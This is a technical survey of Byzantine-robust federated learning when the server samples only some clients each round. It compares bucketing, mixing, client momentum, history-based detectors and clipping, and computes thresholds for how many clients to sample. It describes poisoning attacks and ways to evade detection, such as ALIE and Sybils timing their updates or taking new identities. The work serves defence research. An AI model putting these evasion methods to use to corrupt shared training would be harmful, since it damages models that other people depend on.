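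This drawback is serious when n is small. Suppose 20% of clients are attackers (q = 20%) and each bucket holds two clients (s = 2). The probability that a bucket has no attackers is 0.8², or 64%. With ten clients per round there are five buckets, and at least three of them contain an attacker in 25% of rounds. Without bucketing, attackers would make up at least half of the sample in only 3.3% of rounds. With 30 clients per round, bucketing raises the risk from 0.02% to 13%. The mimic experiment could not reveal this problem because it had exactly five attackers in every round.

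Nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with its n − b nearest neighbours instead of random partners, so it leaves nothing to chance. In the round of seven with b = 2 and two attackers at −10, each honest update's five nearest neighbours (counting itself) are the five honest updates. All five become 1.02, exactly the honest average, and the median of the mixed updates is 1.02 as well. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues compared mixing with bucketing on handwritten digits, using 17 clients with very different data, four of them malicious. These are the lowest accuracies, in per cent, across five attacks:

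| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Again, the number of attackers was the same in every round. When it varies, mixing can make the median less robust. With three attackers in the round of seven and b still at 2, only four honest updates are left, so each honest client's five nearest neighbours must include a −10. All four honest updates become −1.26, and so does the median, which would have been 0.7 without mixing. If the attackers sent −1,000, the result would be about −199. The median withstands any minority of attackers without mixing, but with mixing it can fail whenever there are more than b. In a small sample, where m often exceeds its average by a wide margin, this can cancel the benefit of mixing. The amount of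 computation matters less, since it grows with n², as it does for Krum, and is manageable for a few dozen clients.

### Setting b too low or too high

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the assumed number of malicious clients, b, differs from the true number, m. If b is too low, a rule that meets its guarantee for b can have unbounded error, and training can diverge. This is a worst-case result, so it need not hold for every rule. The trimmed mean fails in this way, but the median does not depend on b.

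If b is set too high, the error grows but stays bounded. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule built to tolerate b malicious clients has a κ of at least b/(n − m − b) when only m are present. Combining mixing with Krum comes within a constant factor of 84 of this bound. The error grows because a rule built for b attackers has to treat any b unusual updates as possibly malicious, including honest ones. The resulting training error is proportional to ζ², so it is small when clients have similar data.

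They tested the trimmed mean with 16 clients on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. The malicious clients sent random noise. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| b | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
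| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Underestimating m by one client ruined training, even though the attack was crude. With b = 3 and random noise from four attackers, a malicious value escapes trimming only where all four lie on the same side of the honest values, which happens in about one coordinate in eight. That was evidently enough to ruin training when it happened in every round. Under sampling, m might exceed b only occasionally, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of one bad round. The harm from a high b carries over more directly, because it occurs in every round.

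Because m varies under sampling, a fixed b has to be high enough for the worst round in the run, which makes it too high for nearly all the others. Suppose q = 10%, n = 30 and T = 500. An average round has three malicious clients, but keeping the chance that m exceeds b at any point in the run below 1% requires b = 11. The trimmed mean then keeps only 8 of the 30 values in each coordinate and discards at least 19 honest ones in an average round. The lower limit on κ from Chen and colleagues is 0.69 in such a round, compared with 0.125 if the server could set b to 3.

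With very small samples, there may be no safe value of b. For ten clients per round and q = 10%, b can be at most 4, and the chance that m exceeds 4 at least once in 500 rounds is 56%.

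## Why rare participation weakens defences that rely on a client's history

The rules described so far treat each round independently. Researchers added memory because an attacker can do harm over many rounds without standing out in any of them, even when every client takes part in every round.

### Small biases add up

Suppose 25 clients report in every round and five of them are malicious. In one coordinate, the true gradient is 0.1, and gradient noise scatters the honest clients' values around it with a standard deviation of 1. The attackers all send −0.9. This value looks ordinary because about one in six honest clients sends a lower one. But the attackers bring the expected average of the 25 values down to −0.1, so the model tends to move in the wrong direction.

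The attack is hard to notice in a single round because it shifts the average by 0.2, while honest noise shifts it by about 0.18 in a random direction. Over 100 rounds, the random shifts largely cancel and leave a total of about 1.8, but the attack's shifts add up to 20. A robust rule limits how far attackers can move the result in one round, but it doesn't stop them from moving it in the same direction repeatedly. The best-known attack of this kind is "a little is enough", or ALIE.

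Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no method can fully overcome such attacks if it ignores which client sent what. Their theorem covers every permutation-invariant method, meaning one whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the senders' names in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all qualify when the server applies them to the current round's gradients. For any such method there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above the best achievable loss by at least the order of

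qσ²/μ,

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The number of rounds does not appear in the formula, so longer training cannot remove the error.

Knowing which client sent each value can help a server distinguish honest variation from an attack. Suppose all clients are honest and have the same mix of data, in which 10% of examples give a gradient of 10 and the rest give 0. Each client picks one example per round, and the true gradient is 1. In a second population, every example gives 0, but 10% of the clients are malicious and always send 10, so the true gradient is 0. In both populations, about a tenth of the values in each round are tens, so a server that has only the values must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. A server that can link values to clients can tell the populations apart within a few rounds, because the tens come from different clients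 each round in the first and always from the same clients in the second.

The theorem requires the number of malicious clients in a round to be at least 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds. Two hundred malicious clients are enough for any feasible training run, but five are too few even for two rounds. The attack still works with small groups of malicious clients. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 clients, five of them using ALIE, every robust rule they tried lost a good deal of accuracy. Allouah and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to the method they analysed for sampled clients.

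### Client momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed client momentum as a remedy. Each client keeps a vector m and, after computing a new gradient g, replaces m with βm + (1 − β)g and sends the result. With β = 0.9, m is roughly an average of the last ten gradients. Because the noise differs from round to round, most of it averages out, and the standard deviation among the honest clients in the example falls from 1 to about 0.23. An attacker who still sends −0.9 is now more than four standard deviations from the honest centre, so a robust rule can easily reject the value. To stay hidden, the attacker has to make the bias much smaller.

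With a suitable robust rule and clients whose data come from the same distribution, the average squared gradient then shrinks in proportion to σ√((1/n + q)/T). It therefore approaches zero with longer training, but the memory must also grow, to the order of √T rounds. In the paper's experiments, with 16 clients on handwritten digits and 25 on small photographs, momentum improved nearly every rule. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls momentum the leading approach in the field.

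Momentum reduces only gradient noise, not the differences between clients' data. The proof also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if attackers could take over different clients in each round, the impossibility result would apply to every method, with or without memory. A long memory can then do harm, because a client that has become honest keeps sending an average that includes its earlier malicious gradients.

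### What sampling leaves of a history

All of this assumed full participation. A server that samples 1,000 of ten million phones per round picks a given phone once in 10,000 rounds on average, and few training runs last that long. In 3,000 rounds, only about 26% of the phones take part at all. The table shows how client histories shrink as the population grows, with n = 1,000 phones sampled per round and T = 3,000 rounds.

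| Clients in all (N) | Average rounds between turns | Average turns per client | Clients with two or more turns | Clients with ten or more turns | Updates from first-time clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 300 | all | all | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3.3% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 80% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.7% | none | 86% |

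The first time a client takes part, it has no earlier gradients to average. If its momentum starts as its first gradient, as in the analysis above, it sends that gradient with all its noise. The second time, it has an earlier gradient, but that gradient is old. Among phones that take part twice in 3,000 rounds, the average gap is about 1,000 rounds. With β = 0.9, 90% of what such a phone sends is a gradient for a model that is long out of date. Multiplying the stored momentum by β in every round the phone misses would avoid this, but after 1,000 rounds the factor is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which leaves practically nothing of the earlier gradient.

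Allouah and colleagues say they left noise reduction out of their method because each client is rarely selected. They can therefore average only over the K local steps a client takes in a single turn. This leaves an error term of the order of κσ²/K that does not shrink with more rounds, and they leave open whether any method for sampled clients can remove it. In their tests with 150 clients, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

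Otsuka and colleagues object that a method without noise reduction fails against attacks like ALIE, and point out that combining client momentum with a robust rule does not help in rounds where most sampled clients are malicious. Their solution is for the server to store each client's last momentum and use it while the client is away. In their tests with 25 clients, existing methods diverged under sampling. However, such a test at p = 0.1 cannot separate the effect of stale momentum from the effect of being outnumbered, because malicious clients make up at least half of the sample in about one non-empty round in five.

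Sampling also removes the advantage of knowing who sent each update. If no client ever returns, the server can't distinguish the two populations with the tens, because each update has a 10% chance of being a ten in either population. With ten million phones, about 370,000 return, and a server could in principle compare their first and second updates to tell which population it has. Client momentum doesn't make this comparison, because each client averages only its own gradients.

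### Comparing clients' histories

Some defences use a client's history to identify attackers rather than to reduce noise. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed FoolsGold to defend against Sybils, which are false clients controlled by one attacker. With ten honest clients, two Sybils were enough to make a model misread 96% of handwritten ones as sevens.

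FoolsGold adds up all the updates each client has ever sent and compares every pair of sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closer a client's sum is to its nearest match, the less weight the client gets. The method assumes that Sybils send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients send different ones because their data differ. It does not require an honest majority, and in one test it stopped 990 Sybils from overpowering ten honest clients.

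That would make it attractive for rounds in which most sampled clients are malicious, but sampling removes most of the history it compares. With ten million phones, most clients' sums contain only one update, so the method works almost as it would without history. Fung and colleagues ran most of their experiments without history and found that the method worked. But when they made the updates noisier, by having five Sybils compute each gradient on a single example and poison only 80% of their data, the method stopped the attack only when it used history.

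Similarity between clients in the same round also doesn't help detect a lone attacker. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server samples 100, about 37% of rounds contain exactly one attacker. To find a match, the server would have to compare new updates with the stored sums of absent clients. For a model with a million parameters, 2.6 million sums take up about ten terabytes, and each late round needs up to 2.6 billion comparisons. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies memory and pairwise comparison as the limits on FoolsGold's scale. A large company could provide enough storage and computing power, but most of the comparisons would still be between single noisy updates.

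Attackers who know the method can also evade it. Fung and colleagues describe Sybils that track how similar they are to one another and send poisoned updates only when that similarity is low. With a strict enough threshold, this takes at least ten Sybils for every honest client whose data counteract the attack.

### Predicting the next update

In *FLDetector* (2022), the server predicts each client's update by taking that client's update from the previous round and correcting it for the change in the model since then. Honest updates depend on the client's data and the model, so they should be fairly predictable, while an attacker's manipulation makes malicious updates less predictable. The server averages each client's prediction error over ten rounds and starts looking for attackers at round 50.

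Such a record hardly exists under sampling. With ten million phones, only about 300 of the three million updates in the run come from a client that also took part in the previous round, and no client takes part ten times. The server could instead predict from the client's last update, however old. But the correction is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the model has changed a lot, so after 1,000 rounds even an honest update could be far from the prediction.

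Differences between clients' data also make malicious clients harder to identify. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested FLDetector on clients with different data and found that in many cases it could not identify the malicious ones accurately.

### Reputations, votes and losses

A reputation condenses a client's past into one number, which the server can use to weight or exclude the client's updates. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three scores, which measure how well an update agrees with the client's past updates, how far it lies from the current round's average, and how regularly the client takes part and responds. Each client's reputation starts at 0.5 and falls faster than it rises.

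The first score has no past updates to use when a phone takes part for the first time. The third penalises rare participation, which the paper treats as a possible sign of a free-rider or an intermittent attacker. On a large network almost every honest phone takes part rarely, so this score lowers everyone's reputation without distinguishing the honest phones. The remaining score, the distance from the round's average, uses no history, but a malicious majority can distort it.

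More recent proposals depend just as much on repeated contact. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) bases a client's reputation on how often a robust filter has accepted its updates, with a factor that grows with the number of tasks it has completed. When most of the clients in a round are malicious, the filter may accept their updates and reject the honest ones, and a phone that takes part only once can't correct its record. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) is designed for networks without a central server. Each node chooses its training partners by a score in which reputation counts for 30%, then weights their updates by reputation as well. On a network of phones, choosing clients this way would favour the few with a record and narrow the data the model learns from. Rare participation does hinder attackers who behave well until they are trusted, because they must take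 part many times to earn that trust.

*FedCmp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "multi-round voting" but keeps no client history, because all the votes take place within one training round. The server picks parameters from a layer near the model's output. For each parameter, it sorts the clients into two groups by the values they sent and gives a vote to every client in one of the groups. Attackers' values tend to fall into the same group repeatedly, so their vote counts differ from those of honest clients. The server then divides the clients by vote count and keeps the larger group. This works equally well for new and regular participants, but it assumes that at most half of the selected clients are malicious, so it fails in the same rounds as the median.

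The simplest record is a client's training loss. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026), each client reports its loss along with its update. The server flags a client if its loss changes too much from one round to the next, or hardly changes while still high, and gives its updates less weight for a fixed number of rounds. With one attacker who misreported its loss, the model reached 84% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 41% for plain averaging.

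On phones, the method could flag honest clients simply because the model had improved since they last took part. A phone that reported a loss of 2.3 early in training and 0.3 a thousand rounds later would show a change of 87%. An attacker's penalty would probably expire before the server sampled that attacker again. The method also depends on what clients choose to report, so an attacker can send a harmful update with an ordinary loss. Karimireddy and colleagues had already noted this dependence on client reports in earlier reputation schemes.

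None of these methods has had a test in which most clients were newcomers:

| Method | Record for each client | Clients in the tests | Clients taking part per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues | sum of all past updates | 10 to 50 honest, up to 990 malicious | all |
| *FLDetector* | previous update, errors over ten rounds | 100, or 300 on one dataset | all |
| FLARE, Younesi and colleagues | average past update, participation, response times | 100 | a subset, chosen by reputation |
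| Loss trends, Bhaskar and colleagues | previous loss, recent flags | 5, for 20 rounds | all |

### New identities and servers without records

The server can use these records only if it recognises returning clients. In cross-device training it often has no persistent identifier for a client, partly because an identifier that links a phone's visits also links what its updates reveal about the owner. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that long-term profiling of clients may conflict with privacy, although their own method also needs to match each client with its previous loss. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, which rules out FoolsGold, FLDetector and reputations based on those updates. Client momentum is easier to reconcile with privacy, because the phone can store the running average itself.

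Researchers also disagree about how easily an attacker can get a new identity. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification, and Younesi and colleagues assume that clients cannot forge identities. Fung and colleagues assume that an attacker can get past account checks by creating accounts or taking over honest ones. If they are right, an attacker can easily escape a bad reputation, because a client whose reputation has fallen to 0.1 can return under a new identity at 0.5. The server could give newcomers very little weight, but with ten million phones it would then lose most of what honest clients contribute.

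Even reliable identities would not help much at that scale. If the server recognised every malicious client right after its first update and banned it permanently, the ban would prevent about 97% of malicious updates with 100,000 clients in the example above. With ten million clients, it would prevent only about 14%, because most attackers would never have been sampled again even without the ban.

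## Sampling enough clients in every round

On a large network, most clients' histories are too short to help the server. Sampling more clients in each round requires no history, because the malicious share stays closer to q in a larger sample. Allouah and colleagues calculated how many clients are enough for FedRo, their name for federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average.

The convergence proof covers only runs in which m never exceeds b. The server therefore has to choose n and b so that m is unlikely to exceed b even once during the run. ε denotes the highest acceptable probability that it does, and the examples below use ε = 1% and T = 500 rounds.

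### A formula for the sample size

The exact risk for a given n is easy to compute, but a formula for n needs a simpler expression. Allouah and colleagues use the divergence between two shares a and q:

D(a, q) = a · ln(a/q) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when a equals q and grows as a moves away from q. By a classical result, the Chernoff bound, the chance that at least a share a of the sample is malicious is at most

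e^(−n · D(a, q))

for any a above q. The bound holds for the exact hypergeometric probabilities as well as for the binomial approximation.

For a malicious majority, a = 1/2 and e^(−D(1/2, q)) simplifies to 2√(q(1 − q)). With q = 20%, each additional client multiplies the bound by 0.8, so ten more clients cut it by a factor of about nine. The multiplier is 0.6 with q = 10% and 0.2 with q = 1%.

The risk for a whole run is at most T times the risk for one round. Requiring that product to be no more than ε gives the condition

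n ≥ ln(T/ε) / D(b/n, q).

This is awkward to use because n and b also appear on the right. If b is as large as it can be, just below n/2, the condition leads to a threshold that depends only on T, ε and q:

n_th = ⌈ln(4T/ε) / D(1/2, q)⌉ + 2.

The brackets mean rounding up. The 4 and the 2 allow for b/n being slightly less than one half, since b has to be a whole number below n/2. For T = 500 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is 12.2. With q = 20%, the divergence is 0.223, the quotient is 54.7, and the threshold is 55 + 2 = 57 clients.

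The last column of the table comes from the binomial formula. It gives the smallest sample size such that it and every larger size, odd or even, keep the risk of a malicious majority below 1% over the run.

| Malicious share q | D(1/2, q) | Threshold n_th | Enough by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 26 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 57 | 41 |
| 30% | 0.087 | 143 | 101 |
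| 40% | 0.020 | 601 | about 420 |

The formula is conservative. With 57 clients and q = 20%, the true risk of a malicious majority over 500 rounds is about 0.01%, a hundredth of what the operator was willing to accept.

The threshold does not depend on N, so 57 clients are enough whether the network has ten thousand phones or ten million. (If the threshold is larger than N, the server samples every client.) Cross-device servers typically receive updates from 50 to 5,000 clients per round, so many already meet the threshold for q = 20%. Training for 5,000 rounds instead of 500 raises the threshold only from 57 to 68. The malicious share q has a much larger effect, because D(1/2, q) approaches zero as q approaches one half.

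*DeFSM* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related task, where clients jointly choose a set of items and each item adds less benefit as the set grows. The method's tolerance of malicious clients depended on their share and the sample size. With samples of 20 clients, increasing the population to 200 and then 500 barely changed the method's deficit (lower is better).

Allouah and colleagues also proved a limit from the other side. In a large enough population, the chance of a round with m above b exceeds ε, whatever b below n/2 the server chooses, if

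n < ln(T/(3ε)) / (D(1/2, q) + 2) − 1.

Both formulas grow with the logarithm of T/ε, so for a fixed q the threshold is correct to within a constant factor, though that factor can be large. In the example, the second formula rules out only samples of three or fewer clients, whether q is 20%, 30% or 40%. The exact calculation shows much more accurately how far below the threshold an operator could go.

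### Choosing b

The threshold guarantees only that some b below n/2 is safe. Sampling more clients lets the server choose a smaller b relative to n, which tightens the robustness guarantee. Allouah and colleagues choose the smallest b above qn that meets the condition for n. A computer can find this value in a few steps.

Even this b has to be well above the average number of malicious clients. With n = 100 and q = 1%, a round has one malicious client on average, but the condition requires b = 9, so the rule must tolerate nine times the population's malicious share. Part of this margin covers real variation between samples. The rest comes from the proof, which bounds the probability that m reaches b, although the guarantee fails only when m exceeds b. Correcting for this allows b = 8, and calculating the probabilities exactly shows that b = 7 is enough.

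Chen and colleagues point out that this analysis always requires the server to overestimate the malicious share, and their own results show that doing so raises the lower limit on κ. In an ordinary round with one malicious client, no rule set to b = 9 can have a κ below 9/90, or 0.1. If the server could safely use b = 1, the limit would be 0.01.

Finding the exact b takes no more effort than using the formula, and it gives a much smaller κ when b/n is near one half. For n = 57 and q = 20%, the condition gives b = 28, where the proved κ of the trimmed mean is 4,872. The exact probabilities allow b = 25, which lowers κ to 98. A guarantee with either value gives little indication of how accurate the model will be. Sampling only the threshold number of clients makes a malicious majority very unlikely, but it does not provide a useful bound on the error in ordinary rounds.

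### The lasting error

When m stays within b throughout, the convergence theorem limits the average squared gradient over the run. Part of the limit fades as training goes on. The part that remains is at most

165κ(σ²/K + 6ζ²).

With a constant of 165, the theorem is no forecast of accuracy, but it does show what the error depends on. For the trimmed mean, κ is roughly proportional to b/n as long as b/n is well below one half. The lasting error is then of the order of

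(b/n)(σ²/K + ζ²).

The server can reduce the first factor by sampling more clients, and the clients can reduce the noise by taking more local steps. Neither changes ζ², which measures how much the clients' data differ.

Larger samples eventually bring smaller gains because b/n cannot fall below q. Earlier lower bounds suggest that methods of this kind cannot achieve a lasting error below the order of q(σ²/K + ζ²). Allouah and colleagues therefore define a second threshold, beyond which FedRo reaches that order:

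n_opt = ⌈max(1/(1/2 − q)², 3/q) · ln(4T/ε)⌉ + 2.

With T = 500 and ε = 0.01, the second threshold is 186 clients for q = 20%, 369 for q = 10% and 3,664 for q = 1%. In all three cases, n_opt corresponds to about 37 malicious clients in an average round, which is enough to keep b below twice the average. A smaller q requires a larger sample because the aim is to keep b close to the average number of malicious clients, and small numbers vary more in relative terms. A sample with one malicious client on average can easily contain five times as many, which almost never happens when the average is 37.

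The next table gives the b that the condition requires and the proved κ of the trimmed mean.

| q | n | b | b/n | Proved κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57 | 28 | 49% | 4,872 |
| 20% | 186 | 65 | 35% | 15 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 261 | 26% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 36 |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 9% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 28 | 2.8% | 0.18 |
| 1% | 3,664 | 68 | 1.9% | 0.12 |

Allouah and colleagues call the effect diminishing returns and write that the improvement saturates at n_opt. This is true of the order of the error, which ignores constant factors. For q = 20%, going from 186 to 1,000 clients still cuts the proved κ by two thirds. The claim about the order is also weak when q is this large, because any b below n/2 is less than 2.5 times the average number of malicious clients, so b/n has the right order at any sample size. The proof treats every q of at least one eighth this way.

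For q = 1%, most of the gain comes at sample sizes well below n_opt. Going from 10 to 100 clients reduces κ by a factor of about 50, while going from 1,000 to 3,664 reduces it by only a third. An operator who expects few attackers therefore has little reason to aim for n_opt. Larger samples also reduce the part of the error that fades during training, so they can shorten training even when they do little for robustness.

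*DeFSM* reports similarly diminishing gains from sampling more clients. Doubling the sample from 10 to 20 clients lowered the deficit from 0.42 to 0.37, and doubling it again to 40 lowered the deficit to 0.34.

### The benefit of local steps

Taking 35 local steps instead of 5 reduces the noise term σ²/K by a factor of seven, which makes it harder for attackers to disguise malicious updates as noise.

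The earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi gives a weaker error bound, which grows in proportion to K and does not vanish even when all clients are honest. Allouah and colleagues improve on it by making each local step smaller as K grows. This keeps each client's model close enough to the one it received that the clients' gradients still average out properly. Local steps still add some error, but it fades as training continues.

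If the step size is proportional to 1/K, 35 steps move the model only about as far as one full-sized step. The phone's extra computation therefore mainly makes the update more precise rather than speeding up training, even though local steps were originally meant to reduce the number of rounds. Once a phone has used all its data, more steps remove little additional noise, and what remains is the difference between that phone's data and everyone else's.

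### Experiments with 150 clients

Allouah and colleagues looked for the threshold in practice by training an image classifier on part of FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters with different data on each client. Of the 150 clients, 30 were malicious (q = 20%). The server used the trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing for 500 rounds. They tested sample sizes from 1 to 56 in steps of five, with b set just below half of the sample size. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

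The experiment's design partly caused this failure. When m did not exceed b, the attackers sent updates with the sign reversed. When m exceeded b, the experimenters assumed that the attackers had taken control and set every parameter of the model to zero. In a network of this type, all hidden units then output zero and nearly all gradients vanish, so honest rounds cannot repair the damage. Attackers who control the server's result could do this, but the experiment did not test whether they gain that much control when m is only one more than b.

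The hypergeometric formula gives the chance of at least one such reset in 500 rounds:

| Clients sampled | b | Chance of at least one reset |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 88% |
| 21 | 9 | 61% |
| 26 | 12 | 6% |
| 31 | 14 | 2% |

The smaller samples collapsed, as the formula predicts. But a reset was unlikely at 26 clients, so a failure there would mean either bad luck or a rule that performs poorly when b is so close to half. On a large network with the same share of malicious clients, the risk at 26 clients would be 26% instead of 6%.

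In a second experiment, 15 of the 150 clients were malicious, and the server used the thresholds computed for q = 10%. It sampled 26 clients with b = 11 for 500 rounds on FEMNIST, and 29 clients with b = 13 for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10. The attackers tried reversed signs, ALIE, mimicry, and "fall of empires", in which they send a negative multiple of the honest average. Allouah and colleagues report the accuracies only as curves.

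These runs show how the rule performs under attack in ordinary rounds, but they hardly test the threshold. With only 15 malicious clients, an average round had two or three, and the chance of sampling more than 11 in any of the 500 FEMNIST rounds was about one in 100,000. The CIFAR-10 test also spread images evenly across clients, so it left out the differences between clients' data that make robust aggregation hard on phones.

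In the third experiment, accuracy against the stronger attacks rose with the number of local steps K on both datasets, which supports the predicted benefit of local steps. However, the FEMNIST runs did not meet FedRo's condition. With 30 of the 150 clients malicious, the threshold is 57 sampled clients per round, but the server still sampled only 26. If b remained at 11, a run had about a 31% chance of at least one round with m above b.

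### Biases that stay within the noise

Sampling more clients does not resolve the objection from Otsuka and colleagues that methods without noise reduction fail against ALIE. A larger sample brings b/n closer to q, but the remaining malicious clients can still push in the same direction every round.

However, "fails" overstates what the theory shows. The theorem covers every attack, including ALIE, as long as m stays within b. It allows an error that never disappears but limits its size, and more local steps reduce the part that comes from noise. How much this matters depends on K and on the phones' data. With one local step and very noisy gradients, the remaining error could be large. With dozens of steps, the differences between clients may well matter more than the noise.

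Otsuka and colleagues' comparison does not settle the question, because every client took a single gradient step per turn, which disabled FedRo's only means of reducing noise.

### When a bad round happens anyway

A more basic objection is that FedRo offers no protection once malicious clients dominate a round. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, attackers could then destroy the whole training in one round of communication. The convergence theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that no such round occurs.

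In the 25-client comparison by Otsuka and colleagues, federated averaging with a robust rule collapsed at p = 0.1 during the first pass over the CIFAR-10 data. Their method, which also uses stored updates from absent clients, remained stable and reached the highest accuracy in most settings.

But an average round had only 2.5 participants (12.5 in the tests at p = 0.5), far below the 57 that FedRo requires for q = 20%. Since the population was smaller than this threshold, the server would have had to contact all 25 clients under the formula. Even a fixed sample of 11 would have ruled out a malicious majority, because only five clients were malicious. The experiment shows what happens when a server cannot or does not follow the condition, but it is not evidence against sampling enough clients.

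Otsuka and colleagues also argue that the required participation rates are too high for efficient communication. This is true in a population of 25, where the server would have to contact nearly half of the clients, or all of them by the formula. With ten million phones, however, 57 clients are only 0.00057% of the population. Sampling 100 clients at q = 20% reduces the chance of a malicious majority in 500 rounds to about one in 100 million. A large operator who knows q and samples at random would therefore gain very little from a remedy for rounds with a malicious majority.

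This approach is vulnerable, like any choice of b, because the operator does not know q. Allouah and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, assume a known upper limit on the malicious share. Suppose an operator expects that share to be at most 10% and samples 26 clients with b = 11, as in their experiment. On a large network, the chance that m exceeds b at least once in 500 rounds is about 0.1% if the true share is 10%, but 69% if it is 20%.

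## Clipping changes so that one bad round does limited harm

FedRo relies on avoiding rounds in which m exceeds b. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) accept that such rounds will happen and limit the harm they can do. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP (PP stands for partial participation), extends an earlier one in which every client reports in every round. Its convergence proof holds even when the server usually samples just one client, who may be malicious.

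In most rounds, clients send the server the change in their gradient since the last step instead of the full gradient. A gradient can't change much when the model has moved only a little, so the server can estimate how large an honest client's change can be and clip anything larger.

### Small rounds and large rounds

The server keeps a running estimate g of the gradient over all honest clients' data. Each round goes as follows:

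1. The server moves the model from x to x′ = x − γg, where γ is the step size.
2. It decides at random whether this will be a large round. The probability of a large round is θ, usually a small number.
3. In a small round, it samples n clients. Each client picks a few of its examples, computes their gradient at both x′ and x, and sends the difference.
4. The server clips each difference to the length λ‖x′ − x‖, a fixed multiple λ of the distance the model has just moved. It combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to g.
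5. In a large round, the server samples a larger number of clients, n′. Each computes the gradient on all its data at x′ and sends that. The server combines these gradients with a robust rule and replaces g with the result, without clipping.

Clients can also compress the differences, for example by sending only a random selection of coordinates.

The choice of λ depends on how fast gradients can change. The proof assumes that the gradient on any single example changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. Without compression, the difference an honest client sends is therefore at most L‖x′ − x‖ long, so clipping with any λ of at least L doesn't change it. The main theorem uses λ = 2L. For a neural network, L is usually unknown, so the operator has to find a good λ by trial and error.

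Sending gradient differences also reduces the variation among honest clients. A dialect writer's gradient may be far from everyone else's, but no client's gradient changes much over a short step, so the differences are close together. Gradient noise shrinks too, because each client evaluates both models on the same examples and most of the noise cancels. With less variation among honest clients, attacks like ALIE can hide only a smaller bias. Client momentum also reduces noise, but only for clients that return. Here the server's estimate retains information from earlier rounds, so the same phone doesn't need to take part again.

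The theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues on methods that ignore which client sent each update does not rule this out, because it concerns methods that receive only noisy gradients, and the full gradients in large rounds have no noise.

### What an all-malicious sample can do

Suppose the model has a single parameter x and the honest gradient is also x, so the best value of x is 0 and L = 1. The model is at x = 10, the gradient estimate is 10, which is correct, and the step size is 0.1. The model moves to 9, a distance of 1. Honest clients report a gradient change of −1, so the estimate becomes 9, which is also correct.

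Now suppose every sampled client is malicious. With λ = 2, the server clips whatever they send to a length of at most 2, so they can put the estimate anywhere between 8 and 12, whereas without clipping they could have made it a million.

The same reasoning works for any number of parameters. After clipping, no vector is longer than λ‖x′ − x‖. Krum and the geometric median never return a vector longer than their longest input, and the coordinate-wise median exceeds it by a factor of at most √2. The true gradient changes by at most L‖x′ − x‖. With Krum or the geometric median, one round can therefore add at most

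(λ + L) · ‖x′ − x‖

to the error of the estimate. In the example this is 3, the distance between 12 and the correct value of 9.

The clipping level falls as training settles. The model moves a distance of γ‖g‖ each round, so a shorter estimate g means a shorter step and a lower clipping level. Once the model in the example has reached 0.1, it moves by 0.01 per round, and an all-malicious sample can shift the estimate by at most 0.02. A fixed limit on the length of whole updates would not shrink in this way.

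The harm can still last a long time. Suppose the attackers raised the estimate to 12 when the correct value was 9. Honest clients in later small rounds report only changes, so the error of 3 stays in the estimate. The model then stops moving at x = −3 instead of 0, because that is where the estimate reaches zero. Only a large round removes the error, because it replaces the whole estimate. Until then, each further bad round can add to the error.

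### The convergence result

Malinovsky and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the expected squared gradient of a model picked at random from the run is at most about

2Φ/(γT) + 4Dζ²/θ.

Φ is the starting model's excess loss plus a penalty for errors in the first estimate, so the first term shrinks as training goes on. The second term is the lasting error, which grows as large rounds become rarer. D depends on the robust rule and on b/n, the share of malicious clients that the operator sets the rule to tolerate. With b/n = 40%, q = 10% and a rule constant of 1, D is about 7. The lasting error is then about 290ζ² if one round in ten is large, and about 2,900ζ² if one in a hundred is.

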